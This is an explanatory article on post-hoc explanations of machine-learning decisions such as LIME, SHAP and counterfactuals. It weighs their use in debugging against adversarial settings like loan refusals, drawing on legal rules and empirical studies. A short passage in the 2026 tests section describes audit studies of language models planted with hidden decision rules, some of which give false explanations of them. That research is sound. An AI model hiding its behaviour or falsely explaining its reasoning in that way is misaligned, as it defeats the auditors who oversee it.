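# Post-hoc explanations of AI decisions in cooperative and adversarial settings

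## What post-hoc explanations are and who gives them to whom

A post-hoc explanation is a summary of a machine learning model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. Organisations use these summaries when their models are too complicated for anyone to read directly. Suppose a bank uses such a model to score loan applications and refuses an applicant whose score is too low. An explanation procedure run on that decision produces a short list: low income counted most against the applicant, a short credit history counted somewhat less, and postcode hardly counted.

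The bank's engineer and the applicant read the list for different reasons. The engineer wants to find any fault in the model, such as treating postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, before it does damage. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) identifies three needs for the applicant: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. The engineer can also rerun the procedure, change its settings and look inside the model, while the applicant has only the list the bank provided.

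Lawmakers who require explanations mostly intend them for the applicant. The European Commission's *AI Act* page points out that when nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, it is hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check must describe the procedure it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand and challenge the result. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score is not enough.

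### The main forms of explanation

The bank's model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers, the features, and returns one number, the score. The features include income, age and length of credit history. The bank then compares the score with a cut-off. Some functions need no separate explanation. In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, each coefficient $\beta_i$ shows how much the score changes when feature $i$ increases by one unit. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the most widely used model types, tree ensembles and deep networks, chain together too many operations for anyone to see a feature's role in the parameters.

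One response is to fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one, and to show people the simple model instead. The usual name for the stand-in is a surrogate. The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME builds a surrogate for the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case (if the case is a text, by deleting words), runs the original model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. Formally, it looks for

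$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the case, $f$ is the original model, and $G$ is the family of simple models that LIME can choose from, often linear models with only a few terms. The weight $\pi_x$ is large for copies near $x$ and small for distant ones. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features with non-zero weights. The explanation is the $g$ with the lowest sum of loss and penalty. In Ribeiro and colleagues' medical example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

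Someone has to choose how quickly the weight falls off with distance and how many features the list may contain. Whatever the settings, the method may fail if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may then be no faithful linear explanation. A surrogate that is accurate for one applicant may be quite wrong about another.

A global surrogate is a readable model that approximates the original model across all cases. The analyst runs the original model on a large dataset, records its outputs, and trains a simpler model, such as a shallow decision tree, to predict them. The tree learns to predict what the bank's model will decide, not who will repay. The standard check is fidelity, the share of cases on which the two models agree. A tree with 95% fidelity disagrees with the bank's model on one case in twenty, and fidelity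 doesn't show whether those disagreements are scattered at random or fall mostly on one group of applicants.

LIME's linear weights are an example of an attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. The other widely used attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work: the Shapley value credits each employee with the average amount that person adds, taken over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there. In SHAP the employees are features and the profit is the model's output:

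$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$, and $D$ is the full set of $d$ features. The sum runs over every subset $S$ that excludes feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in that subset. $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change from also learning feature $i$. The fraction weights this change by the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at thirty features, so software usually estimates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

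The model needs a value for every feature, so to compute $v(S)$ the procedure must replace the values of the features outside $S$. The formula does not specify the replacements, which usually come from a reference dataset. An attribution therefore always measures a feature's contribution relative to the chosen replacements, and it can change a great deal when they change.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show this with a small model that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. The applicant being explained is both, so the output is 1. In the applicant pool, which serves as the reference dataset, 90% are men, 50% are good lifters, and the average output is 0.5. If the procedure fixes only the applicant's sex and draws lifting ability from the pool, the expected output is 0.5, equal to the average. If it fixes only lifting ability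 and draws sex from the pool, the expected output is 0.9. Being male therefore adds nothing when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, for an average of 0.05, while lifting adds 0.4 or 0.5, for an average of 0.45. If the reference dataset instead contains all four combinations of the two features equally often, each feature gets 0.375. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the first pair of averages would think sex was a minor factor, even though the model never recommends a woman.

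Both pairs of numbers are correct by SHAP's own standard. Each pair adds up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output in the reference data (0.5 in the first case, 0.75 in the second). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it together with two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the proof assumes that $v$ has already been chosen. Lundberg and Lee's own definition of $v$ fills in absent features with values typical of people who share the known ones, so a feature the model ignores can still get credit. When Merrick and Taly apply this definition to a second model that uses only sex, lifting ability and sex each get 0.05, because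 every good lifter in the applicant pool is a man.

Lenders made this kind of choice before SHAP existed. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* allows a US lender to pick the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. It also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, instead of giving weights. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. A procedure finds this change by searching for an input $x'$ as close as possible to the real input $x$ for which the model gives the result the applicant wanted. The explanation does not require the provider to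 disclose how the model works or the applicant to understand it. There are usually several counterfactuals for one decision. A higher income might have been enough, or a smaller rise in income together with a change of career, and which of them counts as closest depends on how the procedure measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people a varied set, chosen partly by what they can realistically change.

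### Providers, recipients and their interests

The provider controls the model and gives the explanation, and the recipient receives it. In the loan case, the provider is the bank, and the recipient may be the applicant, or an auditor or regulator acting for people in the applicant's position. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) sort explanations by how the two parties' interests relate. In a cooperative setting, both want to find the model's faults. Debugging is the standard example, since an engineer gains nothing by hiding a fault from a colleague. In an adversarial setting, the provider gains if the recipient accepts the model or the decision, whatever its faults. For example, a bank facing an applicant who suspects discrimination would rather give an explanation that offers no grounds for contesting the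 decision. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose in such settings, because one decision has too many defensible explanations.

"Adversarial" here describes incentives and does not imply bad faith. The bank in the example may have a good model and an honest compliance department, but it would want the applicant to leave satisfied even if it had neither.

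Most real settings lie between fully cooperative and fully adversarial. Medical decision support is fairly close to cooperative. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, observe that programmer, doctor and patient all want an algorithm that detects cancer early and gives plausible reasons for the diagnosis. But Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree". The company that sells the system also wants the hospital to renew its contract, and after a missed tumour it may have to explain the same model to the patient's lawyer.

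Internal audit is harder to classify as cooperative or adversarial. A bank has good reason to want its own auditors to find a fault before a regulator does. But the team that built the model often prepares the explanations, and it may have a launch date to meet. How far the auditors can rely on those explanations depends on whether the bank's interest or the team's prevails, which an outsider can rarely observe.

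Bordt and colleagues point out that someone who will keep giving explanations to the same people has a reason to get them right, because a bad explanation reduces trust later. A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool every day can learn when its explanations mislead, but someone who applies for one loan can't learn this from a single letter.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

To compare these settings, it helps to have a measure of how much an explanation should change the recipient's mind. Suppose the recipient wants to know whether the model is acceptable, which might mean that it does not rely on a forbidden feature. The evidential weight of an explanation is how much more probable that explanation is if the model is acceptable than if it is not:

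$$\text{evidential weight} = \frac{P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{acceptable model})}{P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{unacceptable model})}$$

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the recipient's odds before seeing the explanation by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer is 70% confident that the model is acceptable, which is odds of 7 to 3, and runs one explanation method once, with settings fixed in advance. The method gives a clean explanation, one that shows no reliance on a forbidden or suspect feature, for 90% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones. A clean result then has a weight of 90% divided by 30%, or 3, which raises the odds to 7 to 1 and the engineer's confidence to about 88%. A result that points to postcode has a weight of 10% divided by 70%, or one seventh. It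 would change the engineer's confidence more, lowering it to 25%.

Now suppose an outside examiner, who also starts at 70%, receives a clean explanation from the bank. The bank was free to try several methods and send the most favourable result, and the examiner reckons that it could come up with something clean for 95% of models, good or bad. The calculation is

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.70}{0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.665}{0.95} = 0.70$$

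The weight is 1, so the examiner's answer stays at 70%. An explanation that looks very faithful does not help if the bank could have found an equally faithful and equally clean surrogate for a bad model. The bank might correctly report that its surrogate matches 98% of the model's outputs for similar applicants, but both probabilities in the ratio would shrink by the same factor, leaving the weight unchanged.

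The same explanation can have a weight of 3 for the engineer and 1 for the examiner, because the weight depends on how the explanation came about, including what the provider would have shown if the model had been bad. An explanation with a weight of 1 can still be useful for other purposes. An applicant who learns, truthfully, that £45,000 would have been enough has something to aim for. But the statement gives the applicant little help in deciding whether to contest the refusal, because the model could have offered them the loan at £45,000 whether or not it discriminates.

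## How explanations help a developer look for faults

A developer can test what an explanation method finds. If an attribution gives postcode a large share of the bank model's score, the developer can change the postcode on a few thousand past applications, run the model again and count how many decisions change. They can also train a second model without postcode and see which applicants it treats differently. The attribution only has to suggest where to look, so it can be useful even if it is often wrong.

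### The debugging loop

To debug a model with explanations, a developer picks a prediction, preferably a mistaken one, computes an attribution for it and looks for a feature that should not matter. If they find one, they form a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, for instance that the model refuses people from one district whatever they earn. They test it by changing inputs, retraining or altering the model itself. If the hypothesis holds up, they repair the model and repeat the process on the repaired version.

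Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built a tool that takes a developer from the attribution to the experiment. It works on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks CLIP's internal representation of an image into components, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a stethoscope or printed words. The tool scores each component $j$ by

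$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is how active the component is for this image, $y$ is the model's score for a particular label, and the derivative is how fast that score changes with the component's activity. The user can then rescale the activity to $a_j(1 + m_j)$ and run the model again. Setting $m_j = -1$ switches the component off, and $m_j = 1$ doubles its activity. The user still needs this test because the derivative describes only very small changes, and switching a component off is a large one. In one example, a medical version of CLIP misclassified a melanoma image overlaid with the word "regular". The component with the highest attribution responded to text, and switching it off restored the correct class.

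That fixes one picture, but repairing the model for all pictures is harder. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of doing it when data are scarce and a misleading feature almost always accompanies the right answer. The three methods that draw on explanation techniques generally did better than the two that don't. The most consistent of the three adds counterfactual images to the training data, which breaks the link between the misleading feature and the answer. The other four methods require labels showing which training images contain the feature. Labelling them by hand is often impractical, and the automatic tool that Delzer and Bender tried had trouble with complex features and very rare exceptions. It was also hard to tell which repaired model was best, because the validation data contained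 too few of these exceptions.

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same decision, which is mostly an advantage for a developer because each method may reveal something the others miss. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, reject the idea of a single true explanation and recommend comparing several. If an engineer gets ten leads this way, eight of them false, and each takes an hour to test, the engineer spends eight hours on the false ones but finds two real faults before the model reaches customers.

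### Huskies, horses and watermarks

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports the best-known demonstration. The experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each image LIME picked out, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

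All the students saw the same images twice, and there was no comparison group, so a second look may account for part of the change. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes larger experiments, with 1,150 online participants, that controlled for this. Participants studied five examples and then tried to predict a classifier's output on seven new ones. Those who had studied uninformative explanations did worse than those who had seen none, so extra attention to the images is unlikely to explain the benefit of good explanations.

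*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a fault that nobody had planted in an image classifier that scored well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues that had nothing to do with the sums. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score back through the model to the pixels. For some horse pictures, the heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Test accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the tags too. Cutting the tag out made the classifier's evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

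The program SpRAy sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups of similar ones. Researchers used it to find that one model recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the edges of the images. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes of object without noticing this.

Seven years later, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested under controlled conditions whether such a heatmap is good evidence in itself. They made three training sets from 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. One had a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one had it on half of each, and one had no watermarks. Models trained on the first set did use the watermark. Their score for telling dogs from cats, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals in the test pictures.

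All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever training set the model had learned from. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or equally common on both animals during training explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model, produced similar pictures.

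A bright patch over a watermark is very weak evidence that a model relies on the watermark, because the patch is almost as likely to appear when the model ignores it. The Clever Hans finding still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out and pasted it elsewhere. They got the idea for the experiment from the heatmap, but they might have had the same idea if the model had ignored the tag.

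### Experiments with planted faults

Demonstrations like these don't show how often explanations reveal a fault. Researchers can measure this by building models with known faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) did this for several types of fault, and the results depended heavily on the type.

One research team put every bird in a set of training photographs against the sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The trained model gave 97% of empty backgrounds the label of the animal that had appeared against them, and the attributions fell on the background. The attribution maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map of the background alone, where 1 means identical. Mislabelled training data were much harder to spot. When the team gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images scored between 0.73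 and 0.99 against maps from a model that had learned the right label. Some methods also produced almost the same map after the team replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers.

The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With the three attribution methods in the study, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds. Some people still recommended the faulty model, although most noticed that the highlighting was in the wrong place. They rejected the models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. People may not reject such models as firmly in tasks where they can't judge the predictions for themselves.

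But a real developer often doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a situation closer to this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and linked one class to a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the linked class.

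If the developer suspected the tag and looked at images containing it, attribution maps for the faulty hand X-ray model pointed to it fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag. But maps for a sound model scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same comparison. On the dog photographs, one method's maps scored slightly higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed a reliance on blur, even when the developer knew to look for it.

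The 2022 experiment also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some received a warning about possible misleading signals and others did not. Besides attributions, the team tried TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user matters to an output, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. Participants again rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

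| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Attributions and TCAV gave people without a warning some information, since their median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 3 for the faulty one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and few organisations would cancel a launch over it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. TCAV needs a concept to test, so it can't help a developer who has never thought about hospital tags.

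*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way of scoring explanation methods when the fault is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. The 2022 data offer some support for this, because three of the four attribution methods gave noticeably different maps for the sound and faulty models on hand X-rays without a tag. However, a developer usually has no sound copy of the model to compare.

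The loop therefore protects developers much better from false leads than from missed faults. Developers follow up a false lead with an experiment, which corrects the error. If the explanation of a faulty model looks clean, it gives them no reason to experiment, and the fault may stay in the model until it does damage. Developers need other tests to find these faults, especially tests on data from a different source. In the cat and dog experiment, the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 would have exposed the problem without a heatmap.

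### Tests from 2026

Several recent studies examine how much explanations add to what a developer could find without them. Labarta and colleagues gave their tool to eight machine learning researchers and engineers. Seven found that CLIP relied on text laid over an image instead of on the object, and all eight found that it tended to assign women lower-status jobs than men. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded to their changes rather than on whether the explanation looked plausible. All eight corrected both faults in the examples, including some who had not worked out what was wrong. The study was small, and everyone used attributions alone before they could alter components, so practice may have helped them succeed.

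Hospitals would like explanations to warn them when a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the conditions the models reported were false alarms. The team measured how far each heatmap concentrated on the chest, on the theory that correct decisions should come with sensible maps. At the original hospital, this measure separated right from wrong reports about as well as guessing, scoring 0.48 and 0.52 where guessing scores 0.5. The models' own confidence did better, at 0.65 and 0.66.

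Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based detector never improved it by more than 0.011. For one model, more concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the original hospital made the detector worse in Hanoi. A radiologist might notice things in a heatmap that a single number doesn't capture, but the result gives hospitals little reason to treat a sensible-looking heatmap as a safety check.

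A developer can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. *Pando* (2026) describes tests on models with a planted decision rule, some of which explained the rule truthfully while others gave no explanation or a false one. When the models were truthful, questioning them worked at least as well as any method that examined their internals. Gradient-based attribution was useful when the models did not explain the rule truthfully. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent tries to uncover hidden behaviours in 56 language models. Tools that did well in isolation often failed to help the agent, which did best with tools that only sent the model questions and read the answers.

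*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct measure of the benefit. A coding agent would receive a deliberately broken AI system and an explanation method, which it could run repeatedly within a budget. The method's score would be how well the repaired system performs compared with one the agent repairs without explanations. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues have published the design but no results yet. They also point to an encouraging experiment by Olson and colleagues (2021) on a system that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. Counterfactual images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

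### Questioning a model and defending it

Biecek and Samek argue that explanations should be used to question models, not only to justify them. They distinguish explanations for developers, which should be faithful to the model and help to fix it, from explanations for users, which should be simple and help people accept or challenge a decision. In their view, the well-known objection that post-hoc explanations can hide a bad model's faults behind a reassuring story applies to explanations for users, since a developer who is trying to break the model isn't looking for reassurance.

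This is persuasive for developers who are trying to break the model, but many are not. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a finding by Kaur and colleagues that data scientists often misuse explanation tools and trust the results too much. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) suggests a reason: there is no standard way to turn Shapley values into a statement about what a model does, so people interpret them to fit what they already believe. In one case it describes, stakeholders questioned some surprising attributions, and a data scientist reminded them that models don't approach data as humans do, which is true of every model, including one with a bug in its data. More recent surveys of software developers, in *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), suggest that experienced developers may use explanations mainly to support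 suspicions they already have.

Developers may also prefer not to find faults, for example if they have spent months on the model or have a bonus that depends on its release. A setting is therefore not cooperative just because the person examining the model is a developer. An outside tester whom the bank pays for each fault may search harder than the engineer who built the model.

The invented figures from the bank example show how much this can matter. There, one explanation method gave a clean result for 90% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones, a weight of 3. Now give the engineer three such methods and assume, for simplicity, that their errors are independent. If the engineer wants bad news, runs all three and gets three clean results, the weight is $3^3 = 27$, and confidence in the model rises from 70% to about 98%. An engineer who wants good news might dismiss any bad result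 as a quirk of the method and report only that a clean one turned up. At least one of the three will be clean for 99.9% of acceptable models and 65.7% of unacceptable ones:

$$\frac{1 - 0.1^3}{1 - 0.7^3} = \frac{0.999}{0.657} \approx 1.5$$

A colleague who knows how the engineer works should then raise their confidence only from 70% to about 78%.

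## The argument that ambiguity defeats explanations between opposed parties

A bank answering a suspicious applicant has a stronger motive than most engineers to discard unwelcome results. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail in this situation. They wrote in 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act and some researchers were proposing methods such as LIME and counterfactuals as a way to meet legal duties to explain. Their argument has five steps:

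1. An explanation can justify trust, help someone contest a decision or show them how to do better next time only if it is true.
2. A complex model has no single true internal reason for a decision.
3. Several different explanations of the same decision are therefore equally defensible.
4. In an adversarial setting, the provider picks the one that suits it.
5. The recipient therefore cannot rely on the explanation they receive.

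The first two steps are mainly conceptual, since they concern what explanations are for and what it would mean for a model to have a reason. The third is partly empirical, because defensible explanations might agree in practice. The fourth is an empirical claim about how providers behave.

### Truth and the single reason

Bordt and colleagues base the first step on how people deal with human experts. A customer who dislikes a banker's decision asks for the reasons, considers whether they sound like good lending practice, and may take them to another expert. False reasons are no use for this. An applicant who is told they were rejected for low income, when the real obstacle was their postcode, could waste a year trying to raise their income. A false but plausible story can still make people trust a bank, so the first step has to be about trust that the bank deserves.

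The second step compares an explanation algorithm with a witness in court, whom everyone expects to tell the truth. The algorithm works only from the features, the data and the model's outputs. It can report how far an applicant is from the cut-off, or how steeply the score rises with income, but no fact of this kind determines how much of the decision to credit to each feature.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who both earns less than £30,000 and lives in a certain district, and an applicant meets both conditions. Either a higher income or a different address would have secured the loan. Attributing the refusal equally to income and address is a sensible convention, but the rule doesn't establish that this is the correct explanation.

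The second step therefore holds even for some models that anyone can read. But it rules out less than it seems to, because whether a different address would have changed the decision still has a definite answer. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) develops this point by treating explanations as statistics, which summarise a function much as an average summarises a dataset, and asking whether each one answers a clear question. Counterfactuals do. Attribution methods are supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. The paper contrasts this with computability, where several independent definitions of what a machine can compute turned out to be equivalent, which was a good reason to think they had captured the concept.

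This leaves a gap in the original argument. The first step requires an explanation to be true, but the second shows only that several explanations can be true. A bank with a hundred true counterfactuals can send the applicant any of them without saying anything false, and the applicant's problem is that the bank chooses which one. The argument is stronger if the first step also requires that the provider did not choose the explanation for what it leaves out.

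### How much choice providers have, and whether they use it

Some explanations are clearly indefensible, such as those from a method whose output barely depends on the model. Among the rest, Bordt and colleagues see no way to show that one is more correct than another. They compare the problem to clustering, where two reasonable ways of sorting data into groups can differ without either being wrong. The provider often has many explanations to choose from. On a standard credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The provider can also vary the method, its settings, the reference dataset and the model itself.

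The bank may have a long list of counterfactuals, but if every change that would have secured the loan includes a change of ethnicity, it can't send one that leaves ethnicity out. The bank has the most counterfactuals to choose from when the forbidden feature is one of many influences on the decision, which may also be when applicants are least likely to suspect that the feature was used.

Bordt and colleagues infer the fourth step from the bank's incentives and opportunities, and present no data on what banks do. A real bank might install standard software, keep the default settings and send the applicant whatever explanations it produces. Those explanations would then be as good as an engineer's, but the applicant could not know this.

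The invented figures from the earlier bank example show how much depends on this step. One method, run once, gave a clean result for 90% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones, while a bank that picked its explanation could produce a clean one for 95% of either. Suppose an examiner believes that half of banks pick, and that banks with good and bad models are equally likely to do so. The evidential weight of a clean explanation is then

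$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.925}{0.625} \approx 1.5$$

This raises the examiner's confidence from 70% to about 78%. If only banks with bad models pick, the weight is 0.90 divided by 0.95, slightly below 1, and a clean explanation should make the examiner a little more suspicious. How much a recipient can rely on an explanation is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on facts about providers that nobody in this debate has measured.

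### Letting the applicant ask the questions

An explanation can be as defensible as the alternatives and still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of Kenji, whom an automated system rejects for a job. He would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. By the employer's measure, the extra year is the smaller change. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may base his complaint on the other counterfactual, because it changes a feature that the employer has no right to use. The employer cannot defend the rejection by pointing out that more experience would also have got him the job.

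Many true explanations can therefore exist without harming an applicant who has the right one, but the employer has no reason to supply it. The counterfactuals that help people do better next time concern things they can change, such as work experience. An employer can offer these in a helpful letter without mentioning ethnicity, even though the counterfactuals that expose discrimination mostly concern things people can't change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's *Explanation Hacking* (2024) warns of this kind of abuse and recommends explanations that aim at understanding. Huang and Grote doubt that such explanations are enough for someone who wants to contest a decision, because ethnicity could have changed the outcome without being the main reason for it.

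Huang and Grote propose instead that applicants put their own questions to the model, up to some limit. This removes the fourth step of the argument, since the provider no longer chooses the explanation. But discrimination could take many questions to find. A model might reject a candidate who differs from the real applicant only in being white, or only in being a man, but accept one who differs in both ways. Ruling out discrimination on ten yes-or-no features would therefore mean checking 1,023 combinations. Huang and Grote accept a limit because unlimited questions could let people copy the model or infer private information from it.

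Applicants may not know what to ask, either. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose rejections for low-skill service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over the personality tests that the hiring algorithm used. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it was relevant to the tests. A case worker who had seen similar cases might have suggested asking about it. Huang and Grote therefore recommend providing case workers and warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap remedy that works without them.

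### Repeated dealings and penalties

Bordt and colleagues accept that repeated dealings give a provider a reason to be honest, but they argue that a single explanation can raise trust only if the recipient can also test it. Someone who applies once and receives a refusal letter usually has no repeated dealings with the provider and no way to test the explanation.

But a bank that deals with each applicant once may deal with the same regulator for decades. Applicants can also compare letters, and a court can impose a fine. In a simple model, these pressures deter the bank from picking its explanations if

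$$q\,(F + V) > g$$

Here $g$ is what the bank gains by picking, $q$ is the probability that someone proves it, $F$ is the penalty, and $V$ is the future business and goodwill the bank would lose. Suppose picking saves the bank £5,000 in complaints and legal fees, and exposure would cost it £1 million. Picking stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure is above one in 200.

The bank's chance of being caught depends heavily on whether its explanation is false or merely selective. If it falsely tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the applicant may return with that income and nothing else changed, and a second refusal would prove the explanation false. If the statement is true but the bank chose it to avoid mentioning ethnicity, the applicant who returns with £45,000 gets the loan and learns nothing more. Repeated dealings and penalties therefore restrain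 false explanations much better than selective ones.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how well an auditor could detect cherry-picked counterfactuals. Even with full access to the procedure, the auditor often could not distinguish them from ordinary ones, because legitimate variation in the procedure often affected the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did. They recommend prioritising standard, reproducible procedures over later detection. If a bank must commit to one procedure before it sees the results, someone might be able to prove any departure from it, which makes $q$ larger.

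Repeated dealings also help only if the recipient eventually finds out whether the explanations were good, as a doctor often does. A bank's refused applicants never get the chance to show they would have repaid, so even a regulator who has read the bank's explanations for 20 years may have little to check them against.

### Whether the argument also rules out debugging

If no explanation gives the true reason for a decision, the explanations that engineers use don't give it either. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problems arise in cooperative settings too. In their example, smoking causes a patient's disease, but the data include only variables such as age and blood pressure, not smoking. The explanation may then attribute the disease to age, even if everyone involved wants the right answer.

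Even so, they concede that explanations are useful for debugging and scientific discovery, because at best an explanation can point out some of the factors that contributed to a decision. A partial list is enough for an engineer, who can test it, and an applicant could also make good use of one if they knew that nobody had edited it. The lack of a single true reason affects both equally, but their situations differ in who chooses the explanation and who can test it.

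Two papers from outside this dispute defend incomplete explanations more generally. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to scientific models, which help people understand the world despite leaving things out, as long as users remember where the model departs from reality. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends them against several criticisms, including Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model. Both defences are more convincing for explanations given to scientists and doctors than for those given to loan applicants. Physicists who leave friction out of a model know it is missing, but an applicant doesn't know what the bank left out.

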